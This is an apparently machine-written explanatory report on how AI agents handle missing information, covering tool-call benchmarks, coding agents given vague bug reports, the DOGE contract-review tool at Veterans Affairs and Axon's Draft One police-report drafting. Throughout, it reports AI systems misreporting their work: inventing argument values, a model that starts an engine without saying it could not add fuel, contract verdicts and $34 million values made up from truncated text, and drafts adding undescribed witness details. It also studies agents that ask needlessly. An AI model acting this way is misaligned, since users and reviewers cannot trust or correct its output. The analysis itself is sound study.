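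On a benchmark of financial queries, only 45% of the values with no source in the text were right, compared with 97.5% of those with a source. Both benchmarks deliberately include wrong calls, so these figures don't show how often agents in real use are right. The group with no source also includes both inferred and invented values, because Ma and colleagues sorted values by matching text. Their method would probably put both the party size of 2 and the time of 19:00 in that group.

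### When the user leaves out an argument

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used set of tests for tool calls, includes conversations in which the user omits a required argument. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports one in which the user says "fill up my car" and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, asks how many litres. The benchmark counts this as correct. Arguably, though, "fill up" already gives the amount, which an agent could work out from the fuel gauge and the tank size.

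In another conversation, the researchers removed the refuelling tool, and the user asked the agent to add fuel and start the engine. The same model that had recognised a missing argument started the engine and never said that it couldn't add fuel.

It is hard to say how often current models invent missing arguments, because benchmarks usually combine this error with others. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) notes that the Berkeley leaderboard includes argument errors in a single success score for each call. In another common test, τ-bench, a wrong argument shows up only in the outcome of the whole task.

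*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the Berkeley tests on four models in the same software framework. In multi-turn conversations, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 59.4% of tasks, Gemini 3 Flash in 57.5%, GPT-5-mini in 27.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 26.3%. The scores don't separate out failures that involved a missing argument, and the paper's failure categories don't isolate invented values. Its tool-error category covers nonexistent tools and invalid parameters, but an invented value such as "BOND-1" may not count as an invalid parameter, since it is valid text.

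An argument can also disappear after the model has written it. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on multi-step tasks in which the tools malfunctioned in one of five ways. In one, the software between the model and the tool dropped, renamed or altered arguments, or replaced them with defaults. The model could still reach the right answer by checking what the tool had received and repairing the call. The table shows task completion rates for five of the models.

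| Model | All malfunctions | Lost or altered arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 51.3 | 35.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.3 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.5 | 27.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.0 | 27.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 21.2 | 12.7 |

All twelve models did worse with lost or altered arguments than with any other malfunction. This may be because a tool that runs with the wrong argument can return a normal-looking result, while a timeout produces an error. The scores are based only on the final answer, so they don't show whether the models failed to detect the problem or detected it but couldn't repair the call.

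### How one wrong argument affects the rest of a task

The clearest measurements of what models do with an omitted detail come from older models. For each model, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, started with 600 tasks it had handled correctly. They removed one detail from the user's request, such as a region or a date, and compared the new call with the original. The table gives the percentage of tests with each error after they removed the first detail. The last column shows wrong values when they left the request complete but added distracting information.

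| Model | Wrong value | Argument left out | Wrong value with distracting information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.2 | 7.8 | 20.7 |
| ToolLLaMA-v2 | 55.2 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.3 | 9.3 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 41.7 | 3.2 | 11.7 |

The models usually wrote a value that differed from the original and rarely left the argument out. The test counted any such value as wrong, so some of the "wrong" values may have been reasonable guesses. Each test was a single request, so a model that asked the user for the missing detail would have received no reply.

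Removing a detail sometimes did no harm. If the request still mentioned Japanese, the model could infer the language code "ja". In other cases, the model called another tool to look up what was missing. An agent with a tool that listed the factory's stations might have found S4 this way.

According to Xiong and colleagues, one argument error leads to others. More than half of the failed cases showed several kinds of error at once. Most kinds tended to occur with values that departed from the user's intent. This was especially true of extra arguments that the user hadn't mentioned, such as a limit on the number of results. Such a limit rarely makes a call fail, but it leaves the model reasoning from an incomplete list.

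These correlations within failed cases don't establish which error came first. The categories can also overlap, so one bad argument may count twice. The mechanism is clearer in the bonding station example, where the invented identifier produced the empty result, which then led to the claim of excellent quality.

### Approving a call before it runs

An agent can pause before a call and ask the user to approve it. For the restaurant booking, an approval screen might list the five arguments and their values. This reveals more than a final message does, since the user can see "19:00" before the agent sends the booking. But nothing on the screen distinguishes 19:00, which the model made up, from Rossi's, which the user asked for. A user who checks only that the values look sensible will probably approve both.

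The screen could add a note beside each value, such as "from your request", "tool default" or "not in your request". Software can track each value's source as the agent works, and Ma and colleagues cite two systems that do this, PACT and Agent-Sentry. Software can also search the conversation afterwards for evidence supporting the value, but this can mislead. Ma and colleagues took 59 wrong values that appeared somewhere in the agent's history and showed four judges the surrounding passages. Three judges accepted between 28 and 49 of the values, and the fourth accepted two. Software searching for "19:00" might similarly find the time of the user's last meeting and label the booking time "from your request".

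They got better results from a separate model that read the whole history without seeing the proposed value. It wrote down what each argument should be and where that information came from, and the judge compared these notes with the call. They tested the method on cases where the judge could see a wrong value in the history but not the source of the correct one. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the judges scored 0.40 to 0.49 without the notes, no better than guessing, and at least 0.98 with them.

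These experiments used automated judges, so they don't show whether people would make better decisions with such notes. A person may also need more than the source. In one example from Ma and colleagues, the agent had to pass on a rental car's identifier, 657356933, from a long list of search results. A customer would have to take that number on trust, but could check the car's model and price if the screen showed them.

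An approval screen must also show the values that the tool will receive. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) explains that adapter software may fill in defaults and rewrite arguments after the model writes a call. In one agent, the adapter was supposed to replace a placeholder with the text of a CAPTCHA, the puzzle a website uses to block automated visitors, but it sent the placeholder instead. If the screen shows the call before the adapter processes it, the user may approve one set of values while the tool runs with another.

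## Coding agents with incomplete instructions

An approval screen can list the five arguments of a restaurant booking. A programming task may involve hundreds of choices, and most of them never appear as arguments. Suppose that the bookkeeper of an online shop in Denver sends this bug report to a *coding agent*, which reads and edits a program's files and runs its tests:

> The monthly sales report puts some orders in the wrong month. Please fix it.

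The agent finds the cause. The shop's software records orders in UTC, the international reference time, which is six hours ahead of Denver at the end of March. An order placed in Denver at 8 p.m. on 31 March therefore has a timestamp of 2 a.m. on 1 April, so the report counts it in April.

But the bug report leaves out which time zone determines an order's month. When a customer in New York orders at 12:30 a.m. on 1 April, it is still 10:30 p.m. on 31 March at the shop in Denver. The program's files don't show which date the shop uses for its accounts.

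### Three responses to one bug report

| Response | Message to the bookkeeper |
|---|---|
| Proceed on an unstated assumption | "Fixed. Orders now appear in the correct month, and all tests pass." |
| Proceed and state the assumption | "Fixed. I assumed that the month follows Denver time, not the customer's local time." |
| Stop and ask | "Should an order's month follow Denver time or the customer's local time?" |

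The first response is a silent completion. The bookkeeper would probably check it by looking up the order that prompted her complaint. If that order came from Denver, it now appears in March whichever clock the agent chose, so her check succeeds even if the assumption is wrong. Passing tests add little evidence if the agent wrote them on the same assumption. A line in the code names the Denver time zone, but she would have to read code and know what to look for to notice it.

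The second response, a flagged completion, gives her one sentence to compare with the shop's accounting rules. If the sentence is wrong, the agent has to redo the work. With the third response, she decides before the agent changes any code, but the report stays broken until she answers. The question also covers only one gap, so she can't tell from it whether the agent will later make other assumptions without asking, for instance about refunds.

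### Removing details from software tasks

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, measured how much asking helps. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and other requests (programmers call them *issues*) from Python projects, with tests that check each solution. Human annotators had already judged these issues to be complete. GPT-4o rewrote each one as a short summary without most of the detail, such as code and error messages. Agents running on six models then worked in three settings:

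- In the *full* setting, the agent received the original issue and could not ask questions.
- In the *hidden* setting, it received only the summary and could not ask questions.
- In the *interaction* setting, it received the summary, and the prompt required it to question a simulated user.

GPT-4o also simulated the user. It had access to the original issue, and if the issue didn't answer a question, it replied that it didn't have the information.

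All six models solved significantly more issues when they asked, but still did significantly worse than with the original issue. The largest relative gain over the hidden setting was 74%, which would take an agent from solving 20 of 100 summarised issues to about 35. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score in the full setting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

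At one point the paper describes the 80% as the share of the performance gap that the models closed, which would be a much stronger result. For example, a model that solves 30 issues from summaries, 40 with questions and 50 from the originals reaches 80% of its full score but closes only half of the gap. The absolute scores are also uncertain, because the paper's text puts Claude Sonnet 4 below 47% with questions, while a table puts it above 60%.

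Some of the gain may come from file locations rather than the restored details. The simulated user knew which files needed changes, which agents in the full setting weren't told. Agents obtained this information in 9% to 31% of issues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 60% of the issues where it had a file location and 38% of the others, although the two groups may have differed in difficulty. Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse with locations (52%) than without them (55%), and it often searched the code again anyway. The Denver bookkeeper couldn't say which file needs changing, but the agent can find it without her.

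The models also differed in what they asked. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged about four questions per issue and Qwen 3 Coder about six, yet by one measure they obtained nearly the same amount of new information. The two Claude Sonnet models usually read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek-V2 asked about implementation details that the user often didn't know, and Claude 3.5 Haiku asked three questions from the same template for every issue.

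*Asking What Matters* (2026) tries to train agents to choose better questions when they are allowed only one round of clarification. It measures how much each type of missing information affects success on software tasks and bases its training objectives on the results. For the sales report, such training should favour a question about the clock over one about the file.

The figures from *Ambig-SWE* probably overstate how much asking questions would help in an ordinary workplace. The simulated user was always available and cooperative. The summaries also tended to contain fewer error messages and links and less code than most vague issues people write, so there was more missing information for questions to recover.

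The hidden setting may also have made guessing look better than it is. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled in missing details correctly from its own knowledge, and the tests rewarded these silent completions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that some of this public code was in the models' training data, which would not include a shop's private software.

### Telling complete requests from incomplete ones

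In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each agent either the original issue or the summary, at random, and let it choose whether to ask questions. They told the agent either that it could ask if anything was unclear (the neutral prompt) or that asking was critical to success (the strong prompt). The table gives the percentage of issues on which each model asked questions, calculated from the paper's error rates.

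| Model | Incomplete, neutral prompt | Complete, neutral prompt | Incomplete, strong prompt | Complete, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 | 8 | 82 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 | 0 | 90 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3 | 0 | 34 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69 | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 | 46 | 94 | 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 asked about most incomplete issues and few complete ones under both prompts. The strong prompt made Llama ask about nearly every issue and made DeepSeek-V2 almost stop asking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with a prompt of intermediate strength, asking about 91% of incomplete issues and 24% of complete ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it used the answers well when the first experiment forced it to ask. A prompt that works for one model may therefore not work for another.

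The number of unnecessary questions also depends on how common incomplete requests are, and they made up about half of this test. Suppose a team sends its agent 100 requests and 10 are incomplete. At the strong-prompt rates, Claude Sonnet 4 would ask questions on roughly 8 of the incomplete requests and 3 of the complete ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would ask on roughly 9 of the incomplete requests and 32 of the complete ones, so more than three quarters of its questions would be unnecessary.

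The test counted only questions asked in the agent's first three turns, so an agent that sensibly studied the code for longer before asking would count as having missed the gap. The test was also easy in one respect, because an agent could tell the summaries from the originals by length alone. The bookkeeper's report is harder because it reads like a clear request, and the gap appears only once the agent has found the time stamps.

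### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines 500,000 real sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. The text of the study doesn't give the rates, but a blog post from Cosmic, a software company, reports second-hand that on the most complex goals, Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

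Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for which Claude Code stopped work:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

A question about Denver time could fall in either the first or the third group, so the 13% may understate how often the agent asks about gaps. The most common reason users interrupted, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or correct the agent. In some of these cases, the user had presumably noticed a gap that the agent had passed over.

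A count of questions can't show whether the agent asked at the right times. If 10 of 100 requests are incomplete, one agent might ask about those 10 while another asks about 10 complete ones, and both would have the same count. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the counts. For privacy reasons, its staff couldn't read the sessions to check Claude's classifications. The data also come from one company's product, which is used mostly for software.

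The larger problem is that counting an agent's stops misses the assumptions it makes without saying so. If the agent picks Denver time and carries on, the session looks the same as one with a complete request. Users may not be watching, either. Newer users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users did interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic interprets as active monitoring. But users can't interrupt over an assumption they don't notice, and the time zone may be one line in a long list of changes.

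### Published rules on asking and assuming

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists misunderstood tasks among the main risks. In its example, a user asks the assistant to clean up a desktop, and the assistant deletes all the files. To prevent this, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate".

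An earlier version, from February 2025, also covered the second response to the bug report. The blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among that version's rules. This rule was a *guideline*, the spec's lowest level of authority. Under the October 2025 version, even the context of a conversation can override a guideline, so a developer's instruction to finish without asking questions would easily override this one.

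OpenAI has since revised the spec, most recently on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes that update as clarifying how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes list no change to the rules on clarifying questions, but they also mention small edits without listing them. Two principles from September 2025 apply specifically to agents. An agent should act only within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, and it should minimise and disclose irreversible actions. The agent in Denver could follow both and still choose the wrong clock, because the bookkeeper did ask it to change the report.

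The October 2025 version also describes how a complete request can become incomplete. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, software cuts part of it, and the user may not know which parts the model still receives. If the bookkeeper had mentioned Denver time at the start of a long conversation, the agent might have to guess the time zone she had already given.

Anthropic's autonomy study gives simpler guidance. The company trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks and encourages other developers to do the same. The study also recommends that models raise issues with people proactively. This could include stating an assumption, but the study doesn't discuss when that would be enough. Neither company's guidance sets a threshold for asking. OpenAI also doesn't claim that its models already follow the rules perfectly. *Inside our approach to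 the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the spec partly describes current behaviour and partly sets a target.

Product goals can discourage models from asking questions and stating assumptions. The release notes promote GPT-5.4 as a model that gets work done "with less back and forth", and GPT-5.3 Instant as one with fewer unnecessary caveats. A model that learns to cut unnecessary caveats may also cut stated assumptions that the user needs. However, GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT can show a plan before it answers, and the user can correct the plan while the model works. If the plan mentions the wrong clock, the bookkeeper could catch it there without having to answer a question.

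### The cost of asking

A rough calculation shows when a question is worth its cost. Suppose that Denver time has a 30% chance of being wrong. Correcting it takes 20 minutes of work if the bookkeeper notices at once and 300 minutes if she finds out after filing the accounts. Reading a stated assumption takes her a minute. A question costs 5 minutes if she is at her desk and 60 if the agent has to wait for her to leave a meeting. (All of these figures are invented.)

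| Response | Expected cost in minutes |
|---|---|
| Unstated assumption | 0.3 × 300 = 90 |
| Stated assumption | 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 |
| Question, bookkeeper at her desk | 5 |
| Question, bookkeeper in a meeting | 60 |

Stating the assumption loses about as much time as asking the quick question and far less than asking the slow one. But if the agent also overwrites the original time stamps, even an early correction might take 300 minutes. Stating the assumption would then lose 91 minutes, and asking would be better even with the meeting. The calculation also assumes that the bookkeeper reads the sentence and recognises the mistake, but people don't always take in such a note.

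The delay from asking a question matters more as agents work for longer. A typical turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, so the user is probably still there to answer. But the longest 0.1% of turns had grown to more than 45 minutes by January 2026. A user who leaves during a job of that length may return to find that the agent stopped after five minutes to ask a question. Asking also added steps in *Ambig-SWE*, where Claude Sonnet 4 took an average of 75 with questions and 65 without.

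Training can also produce a model that asks too often. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on images that don't show enough to answer a question, such as an object hidden behind blocks. The model could choose an answer, say that it didn't know, or request help, for example by asking the user to move the blocks. After a valid request, it received a clearer image. The models identified 79.8% of the objects in clear images but only 17.5% when they had to ask first. Hinting that asking might help raised the second figure to 25.8%, but in 16% of cases the models then kept requesting help until they reached the limit.

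De Min and colleagues also found that a high rate of requests can be misleading. They replaced the useful requests with irrelevant ones, such as rewinding the video when the image was a sketch. LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna, a small open model, then chose a request more often than before (49% compared with 37%). Its requests seem to have come from a tendency to avoid "I do not know", with little understanding of what was missing.

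The team then trained two small models with reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and a valid request for help *r* points. The value of *r* sets a threshold for answering, as a benchmark's penalty for wrong answers does. With *r* at 0.75, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. With *r* at 1, an answer can never earn more than a valid request.

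One of the seven test sets consists of video frames in which the important object or action may not be visible yet. Training with *r* at 0.75 raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on this set from 12.4% to 55.6%. Training with *r* at 1 lowered it to 5.4%, and the model made an average of 18.6 requests per question. Each training example allowed only one turn, so the model never lost points for asking repeatedly. In the test, it failed when its requests ran out.

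The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* presents this collapse as the result of equal rewards, but the 5.4% comes from one model on one test set. The other model, LLaVA-NeXT Mistral, was trained with the same reward, and its average accuracy across all seven sets rose from 4.5% to 40.7%, with 3.7 requests per question. Equal rewards remove the incentive to stop asking, but whether a model then asks endlessly seems to depend on the model. The scores don't account for the user's time, so even the successful versions might ask more often than a person would accept.

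## The review of Veterans Affairs contracts

In March 2025, the software engineer Sahil Lavingia used a language model to sort the contracts of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The VA runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics and buys many of its services from private companies. Lavingia worked there for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, which Elon Musk then ran.

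A February executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The VA says it has 76,000 contracts, while Lavingia puts the number at 90,000. According to the news organisation ProPublica, he finished a first version of his tool on his second day, using AI to help write the code. The tool applied the label "MUNCHABLE" to contracts that the VA could cancel.

In June 2025, ProPublica published an investigation of the tool and a separate analysis of its prompts. GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025) reports that a source gave the reporters the code and at least some results from the first attempts to run it. Some of the errors the reporters found may therefore come from early runs and may not have appeared on the list that VA staff received.

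### Two passes over the same fragment

The tool sent each contract to the model twice. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a republication of the prompt analysis, quotes the instructions:

| Step | Text supplied | Task | Permitted entry for missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | first 10,000 characters | fill in ten fields, such as the vendor, a description and the total value | "Not found" |
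| Second pass | the same 10,000 characters | judge whether the contract is munchable | none ("N/A" was only for contract modifications) |

ProPublica equates 10,000 characters with about 2,500 words. At six characters per word, counting the space, the figure is closer to 1,700. Either way, the model received only the first few pages of a long contract. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI had models that accept more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia replied that he had to use an older model that the VA already had a contract for.

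The code cut each document with `text[:10000]`, which in Python keeps the first 10,000 characters and drops the rest without an error message or a mark in the text. Van Buuren shortened his passages in much the same way, but he had the full text and the right answers for comparison.

The model may have had a hint that text was missing. The published prompts include a programmer's comment, after the contract text, about using the first 10,000 characters "to stay within token limits." If the code ran in that form, the model received the comment as part of the prompt. But the published instructions don't cover how to judge a contract when the fragment leaves out necessary information.

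### The ceiling-lift contract

One contract covered preventive maintenance of ceiling lifts at VA medical centres, including three sites in Maryland. Employees use these lifts to reposition patients, and the contract describes them as "critical safety devices for employees and patients".

In the first pass, the model entered "not found" in every field instead of guessing, so the form recorded the gap. ProPublica doesn't explain why the model found nothing. The useful text may have come after the cut, or the software may have extracted little readable text from the file.

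In the second pass, the model classified the contract as munchable. Its explanation cited the lack of evidence for "essential medical procedures or direct clinical support" and justified the classification by "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services".

The second prompt, as published, repeats the start of the contract but has no place for the fields from the first pass, so the "not found" entries never reached the step that made the decision. The model seems to have detected the gap again, since its explanation mentioned the missing evidence, but the prompt allowed no verdict for a contract it couldn't identify. The explanation is a flagged completion because it states the assumption. Without it, the label "munchable" is a silent completion, and anyone who sorted the contracts by label would not see the warning.

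Passing the empty fields to the second step might not have been enough, because the model could still have made the same assumption. A check in ordinary code would be more reliable. If the description field contains "Not found", the program can skip the second step and send the contract to a person.

The prompts may have encouraged the model to flag contracts it couldn't identify. For one broad type of contract, Lavingia told the model to "be more aggressive about termination". ProPublica also found that all the corrections in the prompts based on earlier errors concerned contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia could have told the model not to flag any contract it couldn't identify, which would have protected the ceiling lifts. But the model would still have been labeling contracts without information about them, this time as "not munchable".

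It is unclear whether the full text would have changed the result. The prompt exempted "maintenance of critical medical equipment", which seems to cover the lifts. But it also listed "healthcare technology management" as munchable, and hospitals use that term for the maintenance of medical equipment. Even with the whole contract, the model could have reached either verdict under the prompt.

### Information that no contract contains

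Even complete contracts would have lacked other information the model needed. Lavingia told it to flag services that VA employees could easily take over, and it flagged more than 500 contracts for this reason. A contract describes the work a company will do, but it doesn't normally show whether the VA has employees with the time and skills to do it instead. Cary Coglianese, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies governments' use of AI, told ProPublica that this judgement requires a sophisticated understanding of medical care, management and available staff. Lavingia noted that the VA had a hiring freeze.

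The model labeled a contract for internet service "munchable" partly because the work "could likely be performed in-house". The word "likely" indicates some doubt, but a reader can't tell from it that the model had no staffing information. The prompt also included a question about whether the price of maintenance contracts seemed reasonable, but no normal prices for comparison.

Other mistakes had little to do with missing information. Lavingia had listed compliance reviews and several kinds of audit as exceptions, but the model flagged many such contracts anyway. In one case, its output described the services as essential for accurate medical records and billing, then classed them as administrative support. More text would not have corrected that error, because the model already had the relevant fact and rule.

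### Contracts valued at $34 million

The model's output valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each. Some were worth as little as $35,000, so for those the figure was almost a thousand times too high. ProPublica describes these values as hallucinated.

It also gives two causes for wrong values in general, without saying how many of the 1,100 each one explains. In some cases, the tool gave the model an outdated version of a contract with a misleadingly large amount. In others, the model took an irrelevant number from the page. Whether such an error is a silent completion depends on what the fragment contained:

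| Origin of the wrong value | Was the correct value in the fragment? | Silent completion? |
|---|---|---|
| outdated version of the contract | no, but an old value was | no, the model copied what the document stated |
| irrelevant number on the page | yes | no, the model misread the document |
| irrelevant number on the page | no | yes, the right entry was "Not found" |
| number that appears nowhere in the text | no | yes |

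An outdated contract leaves a gap because the task needs the current value. The mistake is the choice of document, though, since the model didn't make up a value to fill the gap. The error in the third row is harder to detect than the one in the fourth, because a reviewer who searched the contract for the number would find it.

A single value repeated 1,100 times suggests a common cause. Many contracts may share a standard passage that contains the figure, or the model may have filled in the same figure whenever it found no value. The figure doesn't appear in the published parts of the prompt.

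A reviewer who opened one entry would see a plausible price. The problem becomes obvious only in the whole list, where 1,100 identical values add up to about $37 billion. Experts told ProPublica that the tool didn't need to extract these values, because public databases such as USASpending already held accurate ones. Software could have used those values, or at least marked every contract where the tool's value differed from the database's.

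### What the staff reviews could correct

Lavingia acknowledged that his tool made mistakes and blamed them partly on a lack of time and proper tools. He told ProPublica that he "would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says". He expected VA staff to vet the list, and said that nobody terminated a contract without human review and that staff later corrected the wrong values. In *DOGE Days*, his account of the job, he adds that DOGE had no direct authority and that the agency heads made the real decisions.

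The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, told ProPublica that the decisions were based on "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" by career experts, contracting officials and senior leaders. ExecutiveGov (2025) reported in March of that year that career employees could stop a termination if they thought it would harm services to veterans.

The best evidence about those reviews is a September 2026 report by the VA's inspector general, an internal watchdog. Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that on 21 February 2025, officials received orders to review 1,049 contract actions in fewer than 11 hours. Many offices shared the work, but one person reviewing them all would have had less than 38 seconds for each. Four days later, senior advisers and DOGE representatives directed officials to terminate the contracts, even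 though some reviews were incomplete.

Staff also had little room to explain why a contract mattered. An internal email that ProPublica obtained limited each justification to 255 characters.

The February deadline and the email show that a "review" at the VA could be very short. Both predate Lavingia's arrival, so they don't show how carefully staff checked his list. The inspector general's findings also support part of the department's defence. The number of contracts proposed for termination fell as the reviews continued, and *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026) notes that the VA generally complied with the requirements for terminating contracts.

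Lavingia's claim that staff corrected the values is harder to assess. In May 2025, the VA sent Congress a list of 446 terminated contract actions, which it valued at a combined $120.9 billion. The VA valued 16 of them at $1 billion or more, but the inspector general found that none exceeded $150 million. One contract listed at more than $21 billion was worth about $74 million. VA officials blamed a dashboard that miscalculated values and employees who didn't know contracting terms. These errors therefore don't refute Lavingia's claim, but they are a reason to seek evidence of the corrections he described.

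### How much influence the tool had

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them by June 2025. The cancelled contracts included maintenance of a gene-sequencing device for cancer research and blood-sample analysis for a research project. ProPublica doesn't report that the VA cancelled the ceiling-lift contract.

This overlap doesn't show that the tool caused the cancellations. The VA had cancelled nearly 600 contracts by then. If it had picked them at random, about 13 to 16 would have been on Lavingia's list, depending on which total for the department's contracts is right. The overlap should be larger than that even if the tool had no influence, because the tool and the department's officials both targeted consulting and administrative services. But two dozen is a minimum, and the true number could be much higher.

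The timing also weakens the link. Audacy reported that the VA was cancelling 585 contracts after a review of nearly 2,000 professional services contracts. The department announced those cancellations in early March, about two weeks before Lavingia started. The nearly 2,000 contracts in that review are a separate count from the 2,000 that his tool flagged.

In June 2025, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the inspector general to investigate. Their request, published by the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2025), drew on an analysis of more than 650 terminated contracts. According to Government Executive (2025), the request also cited ProPublica's evidence that officials had used flawed AI to make or inform decisions, excluding career experts.

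The inspector general examined 2,210 contract actions and found that the VA had terminated 435, terminated and later reinstated another 100, and never terminated the remaining 1,675. Military Times reports no finding about the AI tool, although the senators had raised the use of algorithms. A reinstatement does not show whether a model's error had led to the termination. Establishing the tool's influence would require a record of who received Lavingia's list, what else they consulted, and which contracts they would have proposed without it.

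### What a reviewer needed on screen

Lavingia told ProPublica that he gave VA employees a list of the contracts with the munchable ones at the top. He had also suggested a dashboard where contracting officers could view flagged contracts. The published accounts don't establish whether reviewers also received the extracted fields and the model's explanations.

Readers can't tell from a contract's position near the top of a list whether the model was missing part of the document. The table shows how an entry for the ceiling-lift contract could have made the gap visible, using an invented length of 80,000 characters for the full document.

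| Item | Label alone | Entry that shows the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Munchable | Not decided, contract not identified |
| Text supplied to the model | not shown | first 10,000 of 80,000 characters (12.5%) |
| Fields found | not shown | 0 of 10 |
| Assumption | not shown | "administrative or related support services" |

Software can calculate the share of text and the number of empty fields exactly, without relying on the model. It could then put contracts with many empty fields in a separate queue, which would help reviewers who have only seconds for each entry. Reviewers can't count as much on seeing the assumption, because the model has to state it, as it did here but might not elsewhere.

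Requiring the model to quote the contract would provide another check. Internet2's *GenAI Use Case* (2024), a note on contract analysis, recommends giving the model the entire agreement and making it quote the relevant term before it answers. For the ceiling lifts, a model that had found no information should have had nothing to quote to support its verdict. If it invented a quotation, software could detect that by searching the contract for the quoted text.

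Relativity's *Auto-populate essential fields with generative AI* describes commercial contract software that links each automatically filled field to a citation in the document. With such a link, a VA reviewer could have opened the passage behind a $34 million value and seen what the number referred to. If the document was outdated, the link would be misleading, because the reviewer would find the same wrong value on the page. To catch that error, the reviewer would also need to see the date of the version and whether a later one existed.

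## Drafting tools for police reports and clinical notes

A citation helps a reviewer trace a value to its source document, but it doesn't help with information that nobody recorded. Recordings leave out a great deal. The audio from a police officer's body camera includes what people say during a traffic stop, but not the driver's shaking hands or the officer's reasons for letting him off with a warning. Several companies sell tools that turn such recordings into official documents.

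Draft One, from the body-camera maker Axon, writes police reports. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the system uploads and transcribes the audio when the officer stops recording. Five minutes later, the officer can request a draft, which a language model writes from the transcript. A standard draft has 300 to 500 words.

### Blanks in the draft

When the audio lacks information that the report needs, Draft One can insert a bracketed placeholder. A sample traffic-stop report in Axon's *Study Overview* includes "[INSERT any checks or verifications performed on the license]" and another placeholder for the reason the officer gave a warning instead of a citation. The placeholders show the officer where Draft One left a gap in the otherwise finished text instead of filling it in.

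The placeholders mark only the gaps that the model detects. Here are three things that could happen in a draft about one traffic stop, none of which anyone mentioned aloud:

| Missing from the audio | Text in the draft | What the officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| whether the officer checked the licence | "[INSERT any checks…]" | a blank |
| the driver's shaking hands | none | nothing |
| the driver's appearance | "a man of average height" | an ordinary sentence |

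The last row shows a silent completion. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) describes a similar one from a test of another tool, where a generated witness statement gave a woman average height and brown hair, although nobody had described her in the interview. According to the paper, spotting such additions depends partly on what the interviewer and the witness remember.

Axon says on a product page that "creativity is turned off" in Draft One to prevent speculation. If this means the model is set to choose the most probable next token, its output is more repeatable but can still be false, because an invented detail can be the most probable continuation.

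### What an officer must do before filing

An officer who tries to submit a report with a placeholder still in it gets an error message. The officer can clear the error by filling in the placeholder or deleting it. Police Magazine, reporting Axon's claims for the product, describes both as acceptable edits. Deletion is the right choice if the officer has nothing to add, but it hides the gap from later readers. A prosecutor, for example, can't tell whether the officer checked a licence and forgot to say so, or never checked it.

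Axon offers several other safeguards, and each department decides how to set them:

| Safeguard | Setting | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| The officer types their name under a statement that they reviewed the report | required, with adjustable wording | an error the officer didn't notice |
| The software plants obvious errors that the officer must remove | optional | an invention that sounds plausible |
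| The officer must change 10% to 40% of the words | optional, and can be a warning only | an error in the unchanged words |
| The software refuses to draft reports on felonies or arrests | on by default, can be switched off | an error in a report on a minor incident |

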